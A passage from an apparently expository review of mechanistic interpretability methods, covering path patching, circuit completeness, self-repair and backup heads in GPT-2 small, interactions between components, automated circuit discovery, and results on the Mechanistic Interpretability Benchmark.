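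The criticism of the test is convincing, but the original difficulty remains. In the three-unit network, a patch can still produce the right output through a unit that is never active in normal use. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence that information usually takes the patched route, particularly when the patch was found by searching for ones that change the answer.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, study more generally how interventions can create activations that a network wouldn't produce naturally. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on the disc's edge, but a patch that takes the first coordinate from one and the second from the other can give (1, 1), which is outside the disc. In three common types of intervention on real models,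 they found that patched activations differed from natural ones more than natural ones differed from each other.

Grant and colleagues say that a difference between patched and natural activations does not by itself invalidate a result. The difference is harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore it, but harmful if it activates a part of the network that is otherwise inactive. They constructed a small network in which a patch changes an example's class as intended, but does so through a unit that no natural example of either class activates. They do not show how often this happens in trained language models.

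Path patching also creates mixtures, though Grant and colleagues did not examine it. In the third of Wang and colleagues' four runs, a receiver reads a sum in which one head's output comes from a different sentence, so the sum may be unnatural even though each term is natural. Using closely matched sentences reduces this risk by keeping the change small.

Researchers can also check directly for unnatural activations. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, compares each patched activation with a distribution fitted to normal runs and flags those too far from it. It classes a flagged activation as harmless if the patch has less than a tenth of the effect of switching the whole input. This rule calls for caution because, as Grant and colleagues point out, a patch that has no effect in one context can change behaviour in another.

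### Sufficient paths and complete ones

Even with ideal replacement values, a high score shows only that the chosen paths are sufficient. In the earlier example of a majority vote among three identical components, a hypothesis that lists any two of them has an average unexplained effect of zero, because those two always agree and the third cannot change the result. Three hypotheses therefore pass the test perfectly, even though each leaves out a component that the model uses.

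The indirect object circuit gave a similar result. With everything outside its 26 heads replaced by averages, its mean logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the performance. A version with only 13 heads, which omitted the negative heads, the backup heads and the three loosely fitting ones, came within 0.1 of the full model, so by this measure there was no reason to include the other 13.

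Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter criterion, completeness, which they test by disabling some of the circuit's heads in both the circuit and the full model. Both should lose the same amount of performance if the circuit contains everything relevant, but the full model will do better if the circuit leaves out a head that can substitute for the disabled ones. A complete circuit has to pass this test for every possible choice of heads, and with 26 heads there are about 67 million choices.

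The researchers could test only a sample of the possible sets of heads. When they disabled random sets or whole functional groups, the circuit and the full model had similar logit differences. A search designed to find failures turned up sets for which the two logit differences were up to 3.09 apart, a gap almost as large as the model's original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation. The circuit is therefore incomplete, and the missing paths are still unknown.

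Hanna and colleagues' reverse test does not establish that the circuit is complete either. It showed that the rest of GPT-2 small could not compare the years when the circuit received the wrong year. A component outside the circuit could still contribute when the circuit is working, or replace one part of it.

The scores also apply only to the kind of input tested. According to Wang and colleagues' circuit, the model finds the answer by eliminating the repeated name, so they predicted that repeating both names would confuse it. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence named John instead. The prediction was right, but the S-inhibition heads also began attending to the second "Mary". The circuit does not explain this behaviour, which could not occur in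 the original sentences because they named Mary only once.

The "greater than" circuit transferred unevenly. It retained 98.8% of performance when the prompt gave the years in which something started and ended, and 88.9% when it gave a range of prices. For a rising list of years it retained 67.8%, which rose when Hanna and colleagues added another MLP and two more heads. When a prompt gave the end year first and asked for the start year, GPT-2 small used the same circuit and predicted years that were too late. When the prompt was "17YY is smaller than 17", where YY stands for two digits, the circuit could have supplied a correct answer, but the model used different heads and MLPs and repeated the year.

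## Measurements of interaction between components

Researchers usually find a circuit by scoring one component or path at a time, then testing the selected ones as a group. The scores predict the result of the group test only if the effects roughly add up. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured how closely they add up in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 pairs of sentences from the indirect object task. The counterfactuals had three unrelated names, as in Wang and colleagues' path patching.

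Every attention head was patched in both directions. Insertion gave the head's pure indirect effect, and removal gave its total indirect effect. The difference between the two is the head's interaction with the rest of the network.

### Two rankings of the same heads

If interactions were small, the two effects would put the heads in nearly the same order. Vaidvanathan and colleagues compared the orders by rank correlation, which is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated:

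| Task | Change to the prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word, singular or plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object | Names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | As in Vig and colleagues' study | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater than | Start year changed to end in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
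| Indirect object | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater than | Start year changed to end in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

They also compared the rankings in models from the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families.

An upper bound that follows from the curvature formula explains much of this pattern. If everything downstream of the component is smooth, then

|interaction| ≤ (size of the component's change) × (size of the change in what bypasses it) × (greatest curvature between the runs)

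The first two factors are small when the prompts are similar. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched values of six heads from original to counterfactual, the interactions grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. But prompt similarity doesn't explain why the correlation was much lower in GPT-2 medium than in GPT-2 small. Both received the same kind of sentences, so the difference must come from the model.

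A correlation over all the heads also counts the many heads that barely matter, and nobody needs to know their exact order. The rankings disagree about important heads too:

| Head | Role | Pure indirect effect (rank) | Interaction | Total indirect effect (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
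| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

Removing head 9.6, a name mover, improves the score, so a ranking based only on removal would place it near the bottom. Testing heads only by insertion would make head 8.6 look unimportant, because its output helps only when other heads also carry information from the original sentence. These results are averages, and for 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the pure effect across prompts was larger than its mean.

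### Backup heads and self-repair

Removing a component can have little effect because later components make up for it, which researchers call self-repair. The best-known case is the backup name movers that Wang and colleagues found. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) disabled the three name movers in GPT-2 small, and the logit difference changed by only 0.28 from its original 2.57. Disabling the eight backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the heads' individual effects would suggest.

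Self-repair also occurs in other tasks and models. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts. They compared how much each layer directly added to the logit of the model's top answer with how much that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output. The fall should be at least as large as the direct contribution, since later layers also lose the input they used from that layer. For most prompts and layers, it was smaller. In one example, when they disabled attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more. Later MLPs that normally lower the top answer's logit also lowered it less. At the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the loss.

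Wang and colleagues had speculated that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. The Chinchilla model shows self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, so self-repair does not require it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would reward robustness.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single heads on ordinary text in several model families. Self-repair was common in later layers but incomplete, and it varied widely from one token to the next. It even occurred for heads in the last layer, with no heads or MLPs after them. The only thing left to cause it was the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by a factor S proportional to its size. If removing a head changes this factor from S to S′, then

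change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct contribution

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head makes the rescaling factor S/S′ 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 rather than −0.5, so a 2% rescaling offsets about two fifths of the head's contribution. By Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate, rescaling compensates for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, and this requires no mechanism for detecting a fault.

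Rushing and Nanda found a second mechanism, in which small sets of neurons partly cancel what earlier heads write. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, which causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

### Switching on or easing off

The cancelling neuron was active all along, whereas the word "backup" suggests a component that starts working only after a failure. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair generally works like the neuron. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the difference between the answers. Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons in steps from their normal value to their value for the opposite statement. At each step they measured the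 contribution of later neurons and other directions in the weights, and fitted a line:

contribution = constant + slope × λ

Here λ is 1 at the normal value, 0 halfway and −1 at the opposite value. The response of a component that switches on after a failure would stay flat up to some point and then rise. Of the 81 later directions that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those opposed the main neurons in the normal run and opposed them less as the signal weakened. Lines fitted at three settings of λ also predicted the responses at settings in between fairly well. The researchers had chosen directions that write words for "true" or "false", so the proportions may not apply to other components. On the indirect object task, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the pattern.

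Opposition between components also occurs without any intervention. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had written, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 would mean exactly opposite directions). The pattern was absent early in training and appeared later. Much of what looks like repair after a component is removed is therefore plausibly later layers no longer cancelling that component's output. This cannot explain the original backup heads, which were found in GPT-2, one of the two families without the pattern.

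Rushing and Nanda suggest another explanation for the backup heads. The residual stream may carry a signal that a name still needs copying, and the first head to copy the name may remove that signal. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began to copy names too.

Whatever the mechanism, a backup can be invisible in the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove that a component's activation, gradient and individual effect may not distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. A simple example is

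output = a + (1 − a) × b

with a = b = 1. Removing b changes nothing, and the slope with respect to b is zero, just as if b were not connected at all. Once a is 0, though, removing b lowers the output from 1 to 0.

They therefore score each head by how much its effect grows when the known heads are disabled. With the three name movers disabled, a randomly chosen backup head outscored a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Disabling other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage did not reveal the backups.

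Vaidvanathan and colleagues found a less consistent pattern. Four of the eight backup heads behave much like name movers, but disabling the name movers left the effects of three of these four almost unchanged. Other backup heads did respond, with the effect of head 10.2 rising from 0.05 to 0.31 and head 11.2 going from harming the task (−0.36) to helping it (0.24). Different methods may explain the disagreement between the two studies. Gong and colleagues set heads to zero and measured changes in the whole output, while Vaidvanathan and colleagues used values from another sentence and measured only the difference between the two names.

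### Interactions within groups

When several components are patched at once, they also interact with one another. For two components A and B,

cross-interaction = effect of removing both − effect of removing A − effect of removing B

For a larger group, Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of removing all its members equals the sum of their total indirect effects plus a cross-interaction for every subset of two or more. Subsets larger than pairs can also matter. In the majority vote among three identical components, removing one changes nothing and removing any two changes the result by 1, so each pair has a cross-interaction of 1. Removing all three also changes the result by 1, so the three together must have a cross-interaction of −2. The 26 heads of the indirect object circuit have about 67 million cross-interactions.

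Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads with values from the three-name sentence lowered the logit difference by 3.68. This is close to the whole model's logit difference of 3.56, measured by Wang and colleagues, as we would expect if no head carried any information about the original names. Replacing only the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, more than replacing all 144 did.

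Replacing only the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44, so the cross-interaction between the circuit and the rest is 3.68 − 4.75 − 1.44, or about −2.5. The other heads help the model while the circuit works, but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit does not. A faithfulness score is computed by replacing everything outside the circuit at once, so it includes all the cross-interactions among the replaced components.

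Cross-interactions can come from at least three different relationships:

| Relationship | Component measured | Other component | Effect with the other intact | Effect with the other removed | Cross-interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | MLP 1 | MLP 2 | 0.374 | 0.590 | +0.216 |
| Serial dependence | Induction head 5.5 | S-inhibition head 8.6 | 1.082 | 0.579 | −0.503 |
| Conditional harm | Negative name mover 10.7 | S-inhibition head 8.6 | −1.25 | −0.62 | +0.63 |

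The two MLPs belong to the "greater than" circuit in GPT-2 small, where each partly compensates for the other's removal. In the indirect object task, head 5.5 sends information about the repeated name to head 8.6, so removing 5.5 matters less once 8.6 has been removed. Head 10.7 harms performance on the task, but about half of that harm depends on head 8.6. Redundancy and conditional harm both give a positive cross-interaction, so the sign alone does not distinguish the two.

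A cross-interaction can occur even in a linear network. If A sends a value of 1 to B and B passes it to the output, removing A, B or both lowers the output by 1, so the cross-interaction is −1. In the example of the head that adds 1 and the neuron that subtracts 0.7, removing the head lowers the output by 0.3, removing the neuron raises it by 0.7, and removing both lowers it by 0.3. The cross-interaction is +0.7, the same sign as for redundancy, although neither component can replace the other. The curvature bound therefore applies to a component and its bypass, but not to two components when one feeds the other.

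### Interaction inside a node

Path patching resolves these linear cases. The direct path from the head contributes 1 and the path through the neuron contributes −0.7, which add up to the true effect of 0.3. Patching whole components gave a confusing answer because both components' scores included the path through the neuron. Rushing and Nanda recommend path patching for a different reason, that it may keep the network closer to its normal states.

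Path patching does not isolate interactions that arise inside a node, because a patched path changes one of the values that reach a receiver, and the receiver combines all of them in a single nonlinear calculation. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested only whole components, but their argument also applies to a single connection. The interaction then depends on the change sent along the connection, the change in everything else that reaches the receiver, and the curvature from the receiver onwards. This is why the path through f0 and f1 in the small network had an effect of 4 or 8, depending on the other paths.

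The softmax inside an attention head can hide the effects of paths that are patched one at a time. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) describe a head that gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0 in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. If we suppress the score of the first position, the softmax moves its weight to the second, which has the same value, so the head's output stays at 1. Suppressing only the second also leaves the output at 1. The output changes only if we suppress both. A researcher who patched the paths into the two keys one at a time would therefore find that neither mattered, however finely the graph separated the head's inputs.

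Edin and colleagues derive the slope of the output with respect to the score at position j:

slope = s(j) × Σ s(k) × (g(j) − g(k))

Here s is an attention weight, g is the slope of the output with respect to that weight, and the sum runs over the other positions. If every position with substantial weight carries the same information, the differences are zero and so is the slope. Every input tested had cases close to this, with an average of between 65 and 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset.

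Normalisation connects paths in a similar way. Even a direct path from a head to the output passes through the final rescaling, where it affects the scale factor and so changes the contribution of every other path. Researchers can hold this factor fixed, but then they measure what the path would do in a network that does not adjust it.

### Removing interaction or reporting it

Some researchers treat interaction as a fault in the measurement. One solution is to define direct and indirect effects so that they always sum to the total effect. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (Ban, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) does this by pairing the total indirect effect with the pure direct effect. In the small network, these are 10 and 2, which sum to the total effect of 12. They add up because the total indirect effect counts the whole interaction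 of 4 as f0's contribution, so a reader can't see how much of the 10 depended on the skip connection.

Edin and colleagues change the gradient calculation. During the backward pass, they hold the normalisation factor fixed and flatten the softmax so that the slopes of redundant positions do not vanish. They also halve the gradient where two inputs are multiplied. For example, if a query is 4x, a key is 5x and x = 3, their product is 12 × 15 = 180. Setting x to zero lowers the product by 180, but the ordinary gradient predicts a drop of 360, because it counts the change once through the query and again through the key.

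These corrections address different problems. The estimate of 360 is wrong, since a patching experiment would give 180. In the softmax example, the estimate of zero for each position alone is correct, since a patching experiment also gives zero. Flattening the softmax replaces this correct answer about one position with an estimate of what would happen if several changed together. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that whether to estimate the individual or the joint effect depends on the causal question. They assume that a change always reaches all the interacting scores, which may be false for some inputs.

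Another option is to use more similar prompts. Swapping the names in the indirect object task raised the correlation between the two rankings to 0.919, but the ranking by total indirect effect then placed all four induction heads outside the top 26. Both versions of the sentence repeat a name, so the comparison leaves out much of the computation that detects the repetition. The prompts with three unrelated names reveal these heads because the interaction is large.

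Vaidvanathan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the interaction, as epidemiologists sometimes do. This seems the better default, because interaction found by exact patching is a property of the network, and removing it in any way discards information. Reporting it for a single component requires patching in both directions instead of one. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) extends Heimersheim and Nanda's argument about logic gates from components to connections. It adds that a circuit chosen only for faithfulness can include just one connection from each redundant set and still get the best possible score.

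Testing all 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small for interactions is feasible, but the number of larger groups soon makes a full search impossible. The conditional method of Gong and colleagues avoids listing the groups. It disables a set of heads and measures how another head's effect changes, which combines all of that head's interactions with the set. Adding the heads it found to the indirect object circuit reduced their measure of incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. The researcher still has to decide which heads to disable first, and a head's own interaction score is an unreliable guide. Heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 all had negative interactions with the rest of the network, as a backup might, but barely responded when the name movers were disabled.

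## Tests against known circuits and benchmarks

Gong and colleagues could check their method for finding backup heads because Wang and colleagues had already identified those heads by hand. For most behaviours, nobody has identified the components involved, so researchers also test discovery methods on networks built to contain a particular circuit, or score a circuit by how well it reproduces the model's behaviour. Doing this for many models and tasks requires methods that search a network automatically.

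### Searching for a circuit automatically

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the backward tracing that Wang and colleagues and Hanna and colleagues had done by hand. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts with the full graph and works back from the output, reaching each node only after every node it feeds. At each node, it tests the incoming connections one at a time:

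1. Replace the value on the connection with its value on the counterfactual prompt. Connections removed earlier stay replaced.
2. Measure how much further this moves the output probabilities from those of the full model. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical.
3. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, remove the connection for good. Otherwise restore it.

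On the "greater than" task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small, and Hanna and colleagues' circuit contains all 68.

Whether ACDC removes a connection depends on which ones it has already removed, so if either of two connections is enough for the behaviour, it keeps only the one it tests second. Conmy and colleagues found one case where the testing order changed the result.

ACDC needs a forward pass for every connection it tests. Edge attribution patching avoids this by estimating all the effects from gradients. EAP-IG refines the estimates with integrated gradients, often using only five points, either between the two inputs or between the corresponding activations. Mask methods instead train a number for each connection, all together, that controls how much of the connection's original value gets through, with a penalty for keeping many connections.

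### Pruning before path patching

Path patching is also slow on large models. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) first discards attention heads that probably don't matter, then runs an automatic version of path patching on the rest. It scores heads with FLAP, a pruning method based on the size of their weights and activations, and adds a second version that multiplies each weight by the difference between the clean and counterfactual activations. The second version gives a score near zero to heads that behave the same on both prompts. Some of those heads are necessary, so APP keeps every head that either version selects.

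The pruning removed at least 56% of heads on average, and the whole procedure used 59.6% to 93.3% less computation than path patching on the full model. Across four models and five tasks, the procedure found 34% to 88% of the heads that the full search selected. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, it selected 19 heads, 18 of which were among the full search's 21. These 19 heads restored 82% of the logit difference, compared with 97% for the full search's heads.

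A low overlap with the full search did not always mean a worse circuit. On a pronoun task in GPT-2 large, APP found 23 heads, all of them among the 73 found by the full search. The 23 heads restored 80% of the logit difference, while the 73 restored 74%. The full search is therefore a questionable standard. Both searches also leave out the MLPs.

### Networks with a known circuit

Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the program determines the correct circuit. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two such networks, one that reverses a list and one that computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". ACDC performed poorly on both when it replaced values with those from a counterfactual input, but recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold when it replaced values with zero. The poor result therefore came from the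 replacement values, not the search procedure.

Researchers train the semi-synthetic models in InterpBench to carry out circuits chosen in advance. A common score on such models is the AUROC, the probability that a random connection inside the circuit ranks above a random one outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5 on average.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

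Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a benchmark for comparing methods on ordinary trained models as well. It covers four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and four tasks: indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Part of the test data is private. For a circuit C, faithfulness is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(full model) − m(∅))

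Here m is the logit difference and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit has the same logit difference as the full model. The benchmark measures f for circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the connections upwards, and combines the results in two ways:

- CPR (circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve of f against circuit size. A higher score is better.
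- CMD (circuit-model distance) is the area between that curve and the line f = 1. A lower score is better.

If f were 1.4 over half the range of sizes and 0.6 over the other half, CPR would be 1, which looks like a perfect match, but CMD would be 0.4. A high CPR means that the circuit does the task well, possibly better than the model, while a low CMD means that it behaves like the model.

Circuits with more than a fifth of the model's connections take up 80% of the range over which these areas are measured. ACDC's "greater than" circuit has about 0.2% of the connections. The scores therefore depend mostly on circuits far larger than those researchers have analysed by hand.

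Some of the results are:

| Method | Planted circuit, AUROC | Indirect object, GPT-2 small, CMD | Indirect object, Qwen2.5-0.5B, CMD | Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-0.5B, CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
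| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

EAP-IG over inputs did best on average across all the tasks and both metrics. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the most studied case in the field, the methods in the table are nearly tied, so doing well on it does little to distinguish them.

Exact patching did surprisingly badly elsewhere, even though the gradient methods only approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that because it is slow, it was run on fewer examples, which may have hurt its results. They add that the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing many. Fewer examples would normally push an AUROC towards 0.5, so they don't explain a score of 0.28. The learned mask, which evaluates connections together, wasn't the best method either.

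*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark, to which three teams submitted eight circuit methods. One team averaged the scores from three gradient methods and a learned mask, which raised CPR on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small to 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG over inputs. Another team discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign when the data were resampled, and achieved especially good CMD scores. On multiple-choice questions in Llama, however, this method had a worse CMD than EAP-IG over inputs (0.45 compared with 0.14) but a better CPR (1.22 compared with 1.05). Arad and colleagues concluded that there was no clear winner.

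### Isolating the effect of one path

The third submission scored whole paths. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, calculate how a change at the start of a path would travel along that path alone. Suppose the path is a → b → c → output, and let x(a), x(b) and x(c) be the inputs that the nodes receive in the clean run. For a counterfactual input x′(a), the changes in the three nodes' outputs are:

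Δ(a) = a(x′(a)) − a(x(a))

Δ(b) = b(x(b) + Δ(a)) − b(x(b))

Δ(c) = c(x(c) + Δ(b)) − c(x(c))

Isolating Path Effects then adds Δ(c) to the final residual stream and recomputes the logits. Each node on the path receives its normal input plus the change that arrived along the path. To delete a path instead of switching it to the counterfactual, the method starts with Δ(a) = −a(x(a)). Only the nodes on the path have to run again.

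In the small network with f0(x) = 2x and f1(z) = z², switching the path x → f0 → f1 → output from x = 1 to x = 0 changes the output of f0 by −2, so f1 receives 1 instead of 3 and its output changes by 1 − 9 = −8. The path's effect is therefore −8 when it is switched alone, as in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' tree. The path x → f0 → output has an effect of −2. Patching the connection from x to f0 gives −10, because the change in f0 then continues along both paths.

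Brunello and colleagues contributed the low-compute calculation and a search. The search starts at the logits and extends a partial path backwards only if its effect exceeds a threshold, on the assumption that a complete path contributes no more than the partial path it grew from. This assumption can fail when paths cancel. If f0(x) = −x and f1 is linear with no constant term, f1 receives x − x = 0 and outputs zero. The partial path f1 → output then has no effect, so the search never finds the two paths through f1, though each makes a sizeable contribution.

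The benchmark scores were very uneven:

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small, CPR / CMD | Indirect object, Qwen2.5-0.5B, CPR / CMD | Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-0.5B, CPR / CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.28 / 0.72 | 0.27 / 0.73 |
| Path deletion | 0.72 / 0.28 | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.47 / 0.53 |
| Path switched to counterfactual | 2.24 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.57 | 0.45 / 0.54 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 2.30 / 0.02 | 1.21 / 0.49 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
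| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 1.82 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.01 | 0.77 / 0.05 |

(One set of circuits could not earn both 2.24 and 0.02, because an average faithfulness of 2.24 is far from 1. Researchers must therefore select the connections differently for each metric.)

With counterfactual values, the method was close to the best on GPT-2 small but did much worse than the gradient methods on Qwen. Brunello and colleagues think the search found too few connections in the deeper model. Lowering the threshold would find more, but the computation required rises exponentially.

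The benchmark also does not evaluate paths, so Brunello and colleagues had to score each connection by summing the scores of all the paths that use it. The sum does not show which connections work in sequence, which is the information a path score adds. The low scores on Qwen therefore do not show that path scores are less accurate than edge scores.

### Errors in gradient estimates

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, looked for the source of the error in attribution patching. Let δ be the change in a component's activation and H the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to that activation. Then

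true effect = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Attribution patching keeps only the first term, so it gave 2 instead of 6 for inserting the clean value of f0 into the small network's run on x = 0. The second derivative there is 2 and δ is 2, so the next term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which is the difference between 2 and 6.

The second derivatives have to include everything downstream of the patched component. Earlier corrections used only the component's own curvature, but Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large and almost uncorrelated with it. Calculating the correct term takes one extra backward pass and does not require the full matrix of second derivatives.

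They measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected once | Corrected in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2 9B, factual prompts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

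The Pythia row shows that one large correction can overshoot. On the factual prompts, most of the error remained. Integrated gradients were about as accurate on the smaller models, but would have taken roughly 25 GPU-days per task on models with at least 8 billion parameters.

The size of the correction relative to the original estimate can also help identify components with large errors. In Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 flagged 40% of components, including 89% of those with errors above 50%, though only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. In GPT-2, the cut-off flagged head 4.11, which is part of the indirect object circuit. Exact patching ranked this head 7th, attribution patching ranked it 27th, and the correction moved it to 12th.

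All these errors are measured against exact patching of one component at a time. Zhang and Wang report that their correction also improves scores on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Even a perfect estimate of these single-component effects would leave out interactions among components that researchers remove together.

### Different circuits from the same model

A method can also give different answers when run again. Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, compared pairs of circuits from EAP-IG by dividing the number of connections they share by the number in either circuit. The average ranged from 0.64 for "greater than" in Llama-3.2-1B to 0.89 for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. For two circuits of equal size, 0.64 means they share about 78% of their connections. The circuits' error rates varied much less. On the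 task with the lowest overlap, the standard deviation was 4% of the mean, so different sets of connections performed almost equally well. Méloux and colleagues also found that edge attribution patching scores varied more, relative to their size, than exact measurements of the same effects.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such differences mean that the model uses different mechanisms. They gave five Pythia models a copying task (after "A B C D … A B C", predict "D") with tokens that were rare, common or in between in the training data, and extracted 75 circuits with ACDC. The circuits differed with token frequency, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found with only one frequency band also helped on the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands retained at least 99% of the circuits'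 performance. When the researchers trained small transformers to use two different rules depending on a cue, the same tests detected a difference.

They also found that a common scoring shortcut can hide these differences. Some evaluations keep every outgoing connection of a component if the circuit contains at least one of them. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

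These results make it risky to treat one published circuit as the only correct answer, because a method that finds an equally good alternative will score lower for every connection that differs.

### Whether faithfulness picks the better circuit

If overlap with a known circuit is unreliable, candidate circuits have to be compared by faithfulness. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits of the same size. They scored faithfulness by KL divergence on one set of prompts, then measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the model on new prompts. For the "greater than" task, they counted correct answers instead. The circuits came from ACDC and three other methods, applied to four tasks in pretrained models. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts.

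The average loss in these cases was only about one to two percentage points on 100 test prompts, so many of the pairs were nearly tied. The losses were much larger with less natural replacement values. When the researchers edited the hand-made "greater than" circuit and replaced values outside the circuit with zero, selecting by faithfulness picked the worse of two edited circuits 53.4% of the time, with an average loss of 25.5 points. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) note in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that changing the replacement values can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

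Geng and colleagues attribute the wrong choices partly to altered signals reaching the circuit from outside. For 100 wrongly ranked pairs, they restored some of these signals to their values in the intact model, which corrected the ranking in 96. They could try up to 50 random sets of signals per pair, which made success more likely, but each set also had to work on new prompts.

### Whether the artificial networks are fair tests

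Using replacement values from other prompts, Geng and colleagues found wrong choices in 8.7% of pairs in InterpBench, compared with 18.0% in pretrained models. InterpBench's artificial networks may be easier to analyse, though the tasks and candidates also differed.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the interaction between each component and its bypass in all 129 compiled Tracr programs in the InterpBench repository. The interaction was zero for every component and pair of inputs in 99 of them. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching had any effect. Tracr stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. A patched component and its bypass can therefore interact only if some operation combines them, for example by comparing two counts.

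In trained models, by contrast, the interaction is often large enough to change which heads rank highest. A method that ignores interaction can recover a compiled circuit perfectly and still fail on a language model. Tracr is still useful for catching methods that fail even on these easier, compiled circuits. InterpBench's models are trained, so they may contain more interaction than the programs they imitate.

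### Comparison with circuits found by hand

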